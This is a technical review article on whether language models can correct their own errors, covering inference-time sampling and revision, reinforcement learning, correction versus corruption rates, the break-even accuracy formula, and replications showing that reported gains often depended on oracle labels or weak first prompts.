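# Self-correction in language models through inference-time search and reinforcement learning

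## What self-correction means and how it is measured

A language model self-corrects when it finds and repairs an error in its own output. Since about 2022, researchers have tried to get models to do this, mainly by letting them use more computation on each answer or by training them with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards through trial and error.

A small example comes from Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, a school problem. A host invites 16 friends, a quarter of whom will not come, so she needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, at $2 a bag. The model subtracted the four absentees, then multiplied the remaining 12 by 0.75 as well, and arrived at 9 bags and $18. The researchers replied: "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." GPT-3.5 now counted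 12 bags and gave $24, which is right. (Its diagnosis was muddled. It named as its mistake the figure of 0.75 bags per guest, which comes straight from the problem.)

The same instruction led GPT-3.5 to change another correct answer to a wrong one. The problem was to find how much Terry spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and four cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated $2.50 a day, or $75 in total. When told to find problems with its answer, it again calculated $2.50 a day but multiplied by 15 instead of 30 and answered $37.50.

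### How a model writes and how it learns

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. As Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, set out, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the question x and the tokens written so far. The generating program picks one, appends it, and the model computes again. The probability of a whole answer y is the product of these steps:

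p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random, favoring more probable ones, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Near 0, sampling is almost the same as greedy decoding; at 1, it follows the model's own probabilities; and at high values, all tokens become almost equally likely. Ordinary generation never deletes text, so a model can correct an error only by writing more after it, with the error still in its context.

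A chain of reasoning is the series of intermediate steps, such as "$2.50 a day" in the yogurt problem, that a model writes before its final answer. Users can prompt a model to write one with a phrase like "Let's think step by step", and developers can train models to write long ones unprompted. The whole text is called the reasoning trace.

Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply a question and a good answer, and the training program makes each token of that answer more probable. Reinforcement learning starts from text the model itself has sampled. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) write both methods as one formula with a coefficient on every token. The coefficient is always 1 in supervised fine-tuning and depends on a score in reinforcement learning.

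Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* introduces the vocabulary of reinforcement learning with the example of a thermostat. The policy gives the probability of switching the heater on at each room temperature. The reward is a number that is higher when the room is near its target temperature. After each round of trials, an update shifts the policy towards the actions that led to higher rewards. With a language model, the model is the policy, a complete response is the action, and there is usually one reward for the whole response.

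*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one way to update a model with reinforcement learning. The model samples 16 responses to a question, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. The training program then computes an "advantage" for each response, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 responses are right and score 1 while the rest score 0, each right response has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the tokens of the right responses more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable, within limits that keep the model from changing too fast. It does not single out correction, so if a response contains a slip, a retraction and a right answer, the slip gets the same credit as the retraction.

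### Two routes and three effects

A language model can use more computation at inference, when it answers, without any change to its weights. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) includes in this category independent attempts made in parallel, work done in sequence, and mixtures of the two. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, describe all such methods in terms of a proposer, which writes candidate answers, and a verifier, which scores them. The verifier can be a program that runs tests, a separately trained model, or the answering model itself. Some verifiers score only the finished answer, and others score each step. In best-of-N sampling, the simplest arrangement, the model writes N answers and the verifier picks one.

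Snell and colleagues reported that matching the method to the difficulty of the question was more than four times as efficient as best-of-N. Extra inference also let a small model beat one 14 times its size on problems where the small model already had some success. But they had first fine-tuned their model to revise answers because prompting an off-the-shelf model to do so did not work, which means the inference-time and training routes overlap in practice.

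Claims about reinforcement learning refer directly to correction. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the reasoning model o1, OpenAI wrote that through this training the model "learns to recognize and correct its mistakes". DeepSeek reported that reflection and verification emerged in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained without human examples of reasoning, whose reward depended on correct final answers and a prescribed format.

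Both routes raise scores, and a higher score can come from three quite different effects.

- The model may make a better first attempt, so that there is less to correct.
- It may make the same attempts as before while something chooses better among them.
- It may repair an attempt that was wrong.

OpenAI's results for o1 show the effect of choosing among answers without revising them. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one sample each. A majority vote, which returns the most common of several sampled answers, reached 83% with 64 samples, and a learned scoring function picking from 1,000 samples reached 93%. Selection therefore added up to 19 points. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the same competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, which may reflect better first steps, more repairs along the way, or both. Accuracy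 alone is not enough to tell which. Some methods deliberately combine revision and selection. In some of their experiments, Snell and colleagues had the model write a chain of revisions and then used a verifier to choose the best answer in the chain.

### What counts as self-correction

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 survey (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues), defines self-correction as using language models to refine a model's responses during inference, possibly with tools or outside knowledge. Majority voting does not meet this definition because it selects among finished answers without refining them.

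The most important distinction within the definition is where the feedback comes from. In intrinsic self-correction, a term from Huang and colleagues, the model has only the question and its own output. The gift bag and yogurt examples are both intrinsic. Outside feedback is information the model did not produce, such as the result of running a program, a message from a proof checker, a retrieved document, or a comment from a person or a stronger model. An improvement made with outside feedback may be very useful, but it is weak evidence that the model can recognise its own errors.

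Intrinsic self-correction is puzzling because, as Huang and colleagues point out, a model able to correct an answer might be expected to give the correct one to begin with. The usual reply is that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. This is true for some tasks. For example, a model asked to name politicians born in New York can check each name separately. Kamoi and colleagues accept the reply only for tasks like this, where checking is exceptionally easy, and think many real tasks are different. Self-correction also takes several abilities, which *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separates into detecting an error, locating it, and fixing it. Kamoi told Communications of the ACM, for *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, that detection is the bottleneck.

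In the examples so far, the model finished an answer and then reviewed it, so there are two answers to compare. A reasoning model may instead change course in the middle of a single trace. The best-known case is the "aha moment" that the DeepSeek researchers printed from an intermediate version of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The model was solving an equation with nested square roots. It squared both sides twice, wrote "Wait, wait", and started again from the original equation. The algebra printed before the interruption is correct, and the restart begins with the same squaring, so the excerpt shows the model re-evaluating its work but doesn't show that there was an error to fix. Correction inside a trace leaves no first answer to grade, so researchers have to look for evidence in the text or in experiments that interfere with it.

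### The four outcomes of a revision

When a model gives a first and a second answer to a question, the answers can be both right, right then wrong, wrong then right, or both wrong. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted these outcomes for a range of models with downloadable weights. The table shows the results for two of these models on GSM8K, a test set of 1,319 grade-school word problems.

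| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 1,005 | 186 |
| Right → wrong | 44 | 44 |
| Wrong → right | 130 | 381 |
| Wrong → wrong | 140 | 708 |
| Accuracy before revision | 79.5% | 17.4% |
| Accuracy after revision | 86.1% | 43.0% |
| Correction rate, c | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Corruption rate, γ | 4.2% | 19.1% |

The correction rate c is the share of initially wrong answers that are right after revision. The corruption rate γ is the share of initially right answers that are wrong after revision. The DeepSeek model and Llama each changed 44 right answers to wrong ones, but DeepSeek started with 1,049 right answers and Llama with only 230, so Llama's corruption rate was much higher, at nearly one in five. Llama's accuracy still rose far more, because it had so many wrong answers to correct. Whether a round of revision raises accuracy depends on both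 rates and on the accuracy before revision.

Papers use different denominators for these rates. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports each outcome as a share of all questions, which can make corruption look small. One of its tests uses the text-only multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Mistral Large changed right answers to wrong ones on 6% of these questions and wrong answers to right ones on 9%. Its accuracy rose from 9.5% to 12.5%, which was not a statistically significant change. But because only 9.5% of the first answers were right, losing 6 points means that revision corrupted 63% of them (γ = 0.63), while it corrected about 10% of the wrong ones (c ≈ 0.10). These rates look more like the result of answering the questions afresh than of carefully reviewing the first answers.

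The count is also only as reliable as the two answers it compares. When Zhang tested the reasoning model Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 650 of its 1,319 first traces hit the token limit before finishing. Some of the apparent revision may simply result from the model having more tokens to work with.

### What a fair experiment requires

Kamoi and colleagues found that many researchers asked only whether models "can self-correct", and so ran experiments that could not support their claims. Kamoi and colleagues split this question into three research questions, each with its own requirements.

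| Question | Information for the revision | First answer | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a model correct its best first answer by its own abilities alone? | Nothing new | As good as the model can make it | The first answer |
| Can it do so with outside information? | Tools, documents or special training | As good as the same resources can make it | The first answer |
| Is the final answer better than other methods give? | Anything available in real use | Any | Strong rival methods at similar cost |

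None of the three allows oracle labels, which are true answers used during the experiment to tell the model when to stop. If revision stops as soon as an answer is right, no right answer can turn wrong, so the corruption rate is zero and accuracy cannot fall. Even guessing would look like self-correction. On questions with five options, picking at random among the other four would fix a quarter of the wrong answers on average. Huang and colleagues found that reported gains vanished once they withheld the labels. True answers can still be used to score the results afterwards, or as rewards in training if the model does not have them when it is tested. A software test is not an oracle label if a user would also have it.

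A fair test of self-correction also needs the best possible first answer. If the first prompt is vague and the request for revision is detailed, the answer will improve, but the improvement may come entirely from the added detail. In one task from Self-Refine, a well-known 2023 paper, the model had to write text using every word on a list. The first prompt did not clearly ask for every word, while the feedback prompt asked which ones were missing. Kamoi and colleagues list other unfair comparisons, such as giving the model a search engine only for the revision, or fine-tuning it to revise but not to answer. Running code only for the revision is fair, because a program can't easily be run before the model has written it.

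For this reason, the Llama column above deserves some suspicion. An accuracy of 17.4% is very low for grade-school problems. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the older but larger Llama-2 chat model got 62% of a GSM8K sample right on the first attempt. Part of Llama-3.1's large gain may therefore come from first answers that were worse than the model could give.

Improving on the first answer is a weak test of self-correction, because revision uses more compute. One round with written feedback takes three calls to the model (answer, critique, new answer), and two rounds take five. The same number of calls could produce three or five independent answers, with the final one chosen by majority vote or by a verifier. A fair comparison therefore needs strong baselines and matched compute, meaning that every method may generate the same number of answers or tokens. Otherwise, a gain from revision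 may be no larger than the gain from extra sampling.

Matching compute across methods is difficult. Methods that generate the same number of answers can use very different numbers of tokens, since a revising model also has to process its earlier attempt and reasoning traces vary greatly in length. Comparisons can also leave out preparatory work. Snell and colleagues chose a strategy for each question by its difficulty, which they estimated from 2,048 samples per question, and they did not include the compute for that estimate in their comparison.

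## When a round of revision raises accuracy

Let p₀ be the share of answers that are right before a round of revision and p₁ the share that are right after it. With a correction rate c and a corruption rate γ, repairs add (1 − p₀)c to the accuracy and spoiled answers take away p₀γ. The change is therefore

p₁ − p₀ = (1 − p₀)c − p₀γ

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, stresses that this is an accounting identity, not a theory of how models behave. It holds for any set of questions whose answers are graded by the same rule before and after revision.

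### The break-even accuracy

Accuracy rises if (1 − p₀)c is larger than p₀γ. Dividing both sides by 1 − p₀ gives the condition

c > γ × p₀/(1 − p₀)

The multiplier p₀/(1 − p₀) is the number of right answers for every wrong one. It is 3 at an accuracy of 75% and 19 at 95%. To gain from revision, a model that is right 95% of the time must repair its wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate at which it corrupts its right ones. Since the repair rate c can't exceed 1, a corruption rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%, lowers this model's accuracy even if it repairs every error. Liu and Meng derived the same rule independently in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* and tested it on seven models.

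Solving the inequality for p₀ gives an equivalent condition that is often easier to use:

p₀ < c/(c + γ)

Every pair of rates thus has a break-even accuracy, below which revision raises a model's accuracy and above which revision lowers it. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured the rates of 11 models by asking them each question a second time. The table shows four of its results on GSM8K, with the break-even accuracy calculated from the rates.

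| Model | Accuracy before | c | γ | Break-even accuracy | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 71.0% | 44.9% | 8.3% | 84% | 78.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 48.1% | 2.7% | 95% | 92.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6% | 23.9% | 3.2% | 88% | 92.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.7% | 7.5% | 0.1% | 99% | 95.9% |

GPT-4 Turbo corrected nearly a quarter of its errors and made only about 3% of its right answers wrong, but its accuracy still fell. Qwen2.5-72B corrected far fewer errors but made almost none of its right answers wrong, so its accuracy rose, though by only 0.2 points. A strong model can avoid losing accuracy by changing very few answers, but this also limits how much it can gain.

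The same thing happened in Zhang's tests on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35% of its errors but changed 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its break-even accuracy was 86.5%, but it had started at 89.3%, so it lost about a point. Olmo-3.1-32B corrected only 21% of its errors but still gained 1.7 points, because it changed only 1.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models tested on BoolQ, compared with 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of causal inference.

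Rewording the revision request tends to raise or lower both c, the share of wrong answers corrected, and γ, the share of right answers made wrong. When Yang and colleagues told Llama-3-8B to look for errors, c on GSM8K rose from 44.9% to 47.9%, but γ rose from 8.3% to 22.3%. At a starting accuracy of 71%, the identity gives a loss of about 2 percentage points, compared with a gain of 7 from repeating the question. A prompt that encouraged confidence lowered γ to 6.5% but also lowered c to 32.9%, for a gain of about 5 points.

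Many papers report only the accuracy before and after revision, which is enough to calculate the difference between repaired and spoiled answers but not the number of either. Reitich uses results from Huang and colleagues to show how far those numbers can still be narrowed down. In their experiments, GPT-4's score on 200 GSM8K questions fell from 191 to 183 after a round of intrinsic self-correction, so it spoiled eight more answers than it repaired. Only nine answers were wrong to begin with, so GPT-4 repaired between 0 and 9 answers and spoiled between 8 and 17. This puts γ between 4% and 9%, but the correction rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. When Huang and colleagues used oracle labels, the score rose from 191 to 195. Because that procedure never revises a right answer, Reitich can conclude that GPT-4 repaired exactly four.

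### Repeated rounds

Suppose c = 0.20 and γ = 0.05, so the break-even accuracy is 0.20/0.25, or 80%. A model that starts at 60% gains 8 points in the first round (a fifth of the 40% it got wrong) and loses 3 (a twentieth of the 60% it got right), so it reaches 65%. If the rates stay the same, it gains 7 points and loses 3.25 in the second round, reaching 68.75%. A model with the same rates that starts at 90% gains 2 points and loses 4.5 in its first round, so it falls to 87.5%. With further rounds, both models approach 80%.

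Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived a formula for this process. They work with a "confidence level", the probability that a right answer stays right, and a "critique score", the probability that a wrong answer becomes right. In the notation used here, these are 1 − γ and c. If Acc_t is the accuracy after t rounds, then

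Acc_t = (1 − γ)Acc_{t−1} + c(1 − Acc_{t−1}) = α·Acc_{t−1} + c, where α = 1 − γ − c

Accuracy stops changing when it reaches a value Upp for which Upp = α·Upp + c. Solving this gives Upp = c/(c + γ), which is the break-even accuracy again. Subtracting the equation for Upp from the one for Acc_t leaves

Acc_t − Upp = α(Acc_{t−1} − Upp)

so each round multiplies the distance from Upp by α. After t rounds,

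Acc_t = Upp − α^t(Upp − Acc₀)

In the example, α is 0.75. The model that starts at 60% is 20 points below the limit, then 15, then 11.25, and after five rounds 4.7. Upp, short for "upper bound", is an upper bound only for a model that starts below it. The accuracy of the model that starts at 90% falls toward Upp. If oracle labels keep the model from changing any right answer, γ is zero, Upp is 100%, and any model that sometimes corrects an error will eventually get a perfect score.

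Yang and colleagues tested the formula on eight models and eight datasets, which covered mathematics, programming, instruction-following, common sense and general knowledge. They used the starting accuracy and both rates from a single round to predict an accuracy curve, then compared it with the accuracy measured over five rounds. In each round they asked the question again and showed the model only its latest answer. The predicted and measured curves were close. In another test they chose the first answers themselves, so that Llama-3-8B started with 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of them right. Its accuracy ended up at about the same level each time, so revision steadily lowered accuracy when all the first answers were right.

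The formula holds only if c and γ stay constant from round to round, and Yang and colleagues show that both were nearly constant for Llama-3-8B. In general, though, there is reason to expect c to fall, because some errors are harder to repair than others. Suppose a model starts with 100 wrong answers and never makes a right answer wrong. It has a 40% chance of repairing each of 50 wrong answers in any round, and it can never repair the other 50. In the first round it repairs 20, so c is 20%. Of the 80 that remain, only 30 are repairable, and it repairs 12 of them in the second round, so c drops to 15%. If c stayed at 20%, the model would eventually repair all 100 answers, but here it can repair only half of them.

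*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) models systems in which a verifier decides which of a cheap model's answers need a stronger model. It divides errors into those the verifier can detect and those it can't. Each round of correction shrinks the detectable errors by a constant factor, but the total levels off at the original share of undetectable errors, or somewhat below it if fixing detectable errors also fixes some of the others.

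### How far measured rates carry over

Reitich tested directly whether rates measured in one setting hold in another. In the main experiment, a model solved an arithmetic problem, then solved it again with another model's worked solution in view. This is outside feedback rather than intrinsic self-correction, but the change in accuracy is still the number of wrong answers repaired minus the number of right ones spoiled, divided by the total. When Llama 3.2 saw solutions by Mistral, it repaired 32 of 81 wrong answers and spoiled 114 of 419 right ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral repaired 263 of 327 wrong answers and spoiled 10 of 173 right ones, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

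The problems had five levels of depth, set by the number of layers of operations, and the rates differed between levels. Reitich measured the rates on two samples of problems and used them to predict the accuracy of Mistral's revised answers on a third. When all three samples had the same mix of levels, predictions from a single pair of rates were off by only 0.8 points on average, about the same as predictions from separate rates for each level. When the third sample was reweighted to a single level, the error grew to 7.1 points with a single pair and 3.8 with separate rates. Rates from a mixed test set can therefore give a poor forecast for an easier or harder one. GSM8K has no depth labels, so Reitich tried six visible features of the questions, such as length, but the rates varied only weakly with them.

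What the model sees matters as well. In one of Reitich's experiments, Llama 3.2 wrote four answers to each of 200 GSM8K questions and Qwen 2.5 picked one. When Llama's original answer stood first in the list, Qwen chose it 79% of the time. When Reitich shuffled the same four answers, Qwen chose the original only 28% of the time. The estimated correction rate rose from 26% to 35% and the corruption rate from 2% to 8%, although nothing had changed except the order. In a programming test, Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them when it saw only the task and the program, and 100 when it also saw material written by Mistral. (Reitich included no failing programs, so there is no telling whether the extra material would have helped to repair any.)

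The many-round formula also assumes that an answer's chance of being right after the next round depends only on whether it is currently right. Reitich tested this on a chain of two different steps. Mistral re-solved problems with Llama's solutions in view, then Qwen verified the results and replaced those it judged wrong. Multiplying the rates of the two steps gave roughly the right result on average within a sample. But on a new sample, using rates pooled over all problem types overestimated the final accuracy by 12 points on pairs of linear equations and by 11 on the deepest arithmetic. Using separate rates for each type cut these errors to 2 and 6 points.

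Revision can also raise measured accuracy without correcting any answers. Most experiments use a program to read the final answer and count any answer it can't read as wrong, so a revision that only makes a correct answer readable looks like a correction. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) splits the change in accuracy for 29 combinations of model and task into a part from questions where both answers were readable and a part from questions where an answer became readable or unreadable. In the 12 combinations where unreadable first answers were common, changes in readability affected accuracy more than changes of answer did. With two much larger models, the part due to changed answers was exactly zero in all five combinations, although revision had raised accuracy by as much as 27.5 points. That part of the study was small, but it suggests that some published correction rates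 partly measure formatting.

Unreadable answers may also explain some of the very low scores for first answers in Zhang's GSM8K data. Qwen2.5-7B got only 21.7% of its first answers right, while Yang and colleagues measured 91.9% in 2024.

### Where a net gain can come from

Suppose a model is told to review its answer, but ignores that answer and answers the question afresh. On a question it gets right with probability q, the chance of going from wrong to right is (1 − q)q and the chance of going from right to wrong is q(1 − q). These are equal, so accuracy stays the same on average, however many individual answers change. Both c and γ can therefore be well above zero without any self-correction.

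For accuracy to rise, the second attempt has to be better than the first, or the model has to change its wrong answers more often than its right ones. Suppose now that it flags a share d of its wrong answers and a share f of its right ones, and answers only the flagged questions afresh. The expected change in accuracy is

q(1 − q)(d − f)

With q = 0.6, d = 0.5 and f = 0.1, the gain is 9.6 points. There is no gain if the model flags right and wrong answers equally often. There is also none when q is zero, because every new attempt will be wrong too.

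*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) splits the two rates similarly. The correction rate is the chance of detecting an error times the chance of repairing it once detected, and the corruption rate is the chance of a false alarm times the chance that the resulting revision breaks a right answer. The study's correction method supplies a reference value with each flag. Without that value, the model has almost no chance of repairing errors about obscure chemical facts it never learned, so detection can improve without changing accuracy.

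Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured whether models can tell their own right answers from their wrong ones. Their measure is the generation-verification gap, the accuracy gained when a model's judgments of its own samples decide how much weight each sample gets. If J(f) is the expected accuracy of a model f and w is the weight that its judgments give to each answer, then

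gap(f) = J(f reweighted by w) − J(f)

In the simplest case, w is 1 for an answer the model accepts and 0 for one it rejects. Suppose that on the same question, with q = 0.6, the model accepts 90% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Right answers then make up 0.54/(0.54 + 0.20), or 73%, of those it accepts, so the gap is 13 points. Because a model that is 99% accurate can gain at most one point, Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room for improvement. In this example the relative gap is 13/40, or about a third. A positive gap makes self-correction possible, but because the gap measures selection among finished answers, the model still has to produce a right answer to replace the wrong one.

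Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from Qwen, Llama and Yi models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and had the models judge each answer once. One method scored each answer by the probability the model gave to the word "Correct". In others, the model wrote out its reasoning before giving a mark or a verdict, or compared answers in pairs in a knockout tournament. On GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of competition problems, small models such as Llama-2 7B gained nothing from nearly all the methods. With written reasoning and a mark out of ten, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used to train the model. The absolute gains were modest. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model, three methods each gave 2.1 to 2.5 points, and keeping only answers that passed all three gave 3.7.

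On some tasks the gap nearly disappeared. Song and colleagues tested Qwen-2 models on 3,610 trivia questions from the Natural Questions dataset, and every gap was below one point, even though the models' accuracy was at most 41%. Their explanation is that a model either learned the fact or did not, and judging an answer draws on the same knowledge as giving it. A finished Sudoku grid is much easier to check than to fill in, so the gap should be larger there. On four-by-four puzzles, the largest Qwen-2 model gained 17 points from a starting accuracy of 9%, but the smaller ones gained nothing. Checking a grid still takes several steps of reasoning, which the smaller models may have been unable to carry out. A model may therefore be unable to check an answer even when the task is easy to check in theory.

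The gap also shrank with repeated training. When Song and colleagues trained Qwen-1.5 models over several rounds on answers the models had accepted, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of all sizes. The models' answers became less varied too. Given many attempts at a question, the trained models were less likely than before to get at least one right, perhaps because they had rejected correct but unusual answers. Part of the early improvement came only from learning the required answer format.

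### Recognising facts and recognising one's own errors

More recent experiments complicate the result on trivia. They show that models go through a stage, both when learning a fact and when forgetting it, in which they can verify the fact but not recall it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a nonexistent disease, and tested them throughout training. The models could tell whether a proposed answer was right before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, they soon lost the ability to produce the answers, but their ability to recognise them declined more slowly.

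Davidson and colleagues found similar gaps in commercial models on facts that few websites cover. GPT-5.4 was right half the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When it was shown a score, it accepted correct ones 80% of the time and rejected wrong ones 88% of the time. Longer reasoning did not meaningfully change its accuracy in recalling or verifying facts.

These results conflict less with those of Song and colleagues than they seem to. Song's models judged their own answers, while Davidson and colleagues supplied the candidates. A model may easily reject a false answer from outside because it would never have given that answer, but it already finds its own false answers plausible. Davidson and colleagues didn't test selection among a model's own samples, so the gap they found is weak evidence that models can correct their own factual errors.

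*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), which compares how models judge their own and each other's solutions, supports this distinction. It reports that self-verification brought little gain on any task, and that models often favored solutions resembling their own reasoning. As models became stronger, they became better at verifying the work of other model families but worse at verifying their own. This seems at odds with the growth in the relative gap that Song and colleagues saw. The results may differ because Song's main experiments left out models with further training after the first stage, and training for reasoning can strengthen the preference for familiar solutions.

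*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a model can nonetheless verify right answers it cannot generate. The proof concerns verifiers that score an answer by how much training has changed the model's probability of writing it. Such a verifier can score right answers above wrong ones even if training raises the probability of the right ones by no more than a constant factor, so an answer that the model almost never wrote before can remain almost as rare. In an accompanying experiment, a small model learned to verify, but not to find, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start.

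*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model only to judge its own answers also improved the answers it produced, on several benchmarks by about as much as ordinary training did. This improvement raises p₀, the accuracy of the first attempt. Training the model to produce better answers did not make it better at judging them.

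## Experiments that ask a model to review its own answer

The most direct test of self-correction is to ask a model to criticise its own answer to a question and then write a new one. The researcher can repeat this for any number of rounds.

Three papers from 2023 made this loop popular. In Self-Refine, Madaan and colleagues had one model write a draft, comment on it and rewrite it. Kim, Baldi and McAleer used a similar loop, RCI (recursive criticism and improvement), to make models better at operating a computer, and also tried it on reasoning questions. Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, lets a model attempt the same task several times. After a failure, the model writes a note about what went wrong and reads it before trying again. Shinn and colleagues call this "verbal reinforcement learning", but the model's weights do not change.

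The gains looked large. When a model had to write text using a list of required words, Self-Refine raised the share it used from 44% to 67%. RCI gained about 7 points on GSM8K and about 15 on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

### The 2023 claims without the true answers

Huang and colleagues repeated the reasoning experiments on the same datasets, with and without oracle labels. Without the labels, the model itself had to decide whether to keep its answer. They tested GPT-3.5 on the full test sets. To save money, they tested the other models on 200 questions from each set, or 100 from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The table gives accuracy in percent after at most two rounds of revision.

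| Model and test | First answer | Round 1 | Round 2 | With oracle labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | not tested |
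| Llama-2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | not tested |

Every score rose with oracle labels, as the 2023 papers had reported, but no model ended above its first score without them. Random guessing would also have produced most of the gain with labels on CommonSenseQA, which has five options per question. GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with labels, and two rounds of random guessing among the untried options would have taken it to about 88%.

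GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA halved after one round of self-review, so the model must have changed roughly half or more of its right answers to wrong ones. Huang and colleagues think the main problem is that models cannot properly judge their own reasoning. The wrong options on CommonSenseQA also look relevant enough that a model told to find a fault may switch to one of them.

The wording of those instructions explains part of the drop in accuracy. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were told to "find problems" with their answers, which implies that there are some. For GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2, the researchers used a neutral prompt, which said that the answer might be right or wrong. Llama-2 still lost 18.5 points on GSM8K in the first round. A third prompt, which asked it only to verify the answer and explain, cut that loss to 4 points, but the score fell to 41.5% after a second round. On CommonSenseQA,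 the third prompt lowered accuracy more than the neutral one after the first round, but less after the second.

The evidence of harm is weaker for the strongest models. Across the three wordings, GPT-4 Turbo's score on GSM8K after two rounds was 0.5 to 1.5 points below its first score. That is a difference of one to three questions in a sample of 200, which could easily be chance. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0%, a net loss of 13 questions, which is harder to attribute to chance. A cautious reading is that revision hurt weaker models' scores badly, hurt GPT-4's somewhat, and gave GPT-4 Turbo no detectable benefit.

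### Debate and better first prompts

Several copies of a model may be able to judge each other's answers even if a model can't judge its own. In multi-agent debate, the copies answer separately, read one another's answers and then answer again. Huang and colleagues repeated an earlier debate experiment with three copies of GPT-3.5, using the original prompts but all of GSM8K instead of 100 questions. They compared debate with a majority vote over the same number of answers.

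| Answers generated | Debate | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

Debate improved on a single answer, which was right 76.7% of the time. But the second round of debate added nothing, while three more votes added almost three percentage points. Huang and colleagues conclude that debate works as a kind of vote tallied by the models, and that it works less well than simply counting the answers. The comparison slightly favours debate because it matches the number of answers but ignores the computation needed to read the other copies' work.

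Self-Refine's gain on the writing task depended on its vague first prompt. Huang and colleagues ran the original prompts on a newer version of GPT-3.5 and again found a gain, with the share of required words used rising from 53.0% to 61.1%. They then added a sentence to the first prompt asking for a paragraph that included all of the words. With one model call each, the first drafts now used 81.8% of the words, well above what revision had achieved with the original prompts. Applying Self-Refine to these drafts lowered the figure to 75.1% and brought the total to seven calls.

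In their 2024 survey, Kamoi and colleagues found similar faults across the literature. RCI revised only wrong answers, and Reflexion based its feedback on whether an answer matched the true one. In some Self-Refine tasks, the examples in the first prompt showed the wrong kind of output. Researchers studying harmful text often asked for harmless output only at the revision stage, although a user could have asked for it at the start. After setting such studies aside, Kamoi and colleagues concluded that no major work had shown a prompted model improving its answers to general tasks using its own feedback. Other researchers had also reported failures in programming, planning and graph colouring.

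In their survey, Kamoi and colleagues were more positive about revision with reliable outside feedback and about models fine-tuned to revise, usually on large sets of examples. Models could generally use good feedback but had trouble producing it, so they recommend that researchers measure the accuracy of the feedback as well as the final score. They left open whether self-correction works better than other uses of the same computation, because few papers had compared it with a strong alternative such as majority voting.

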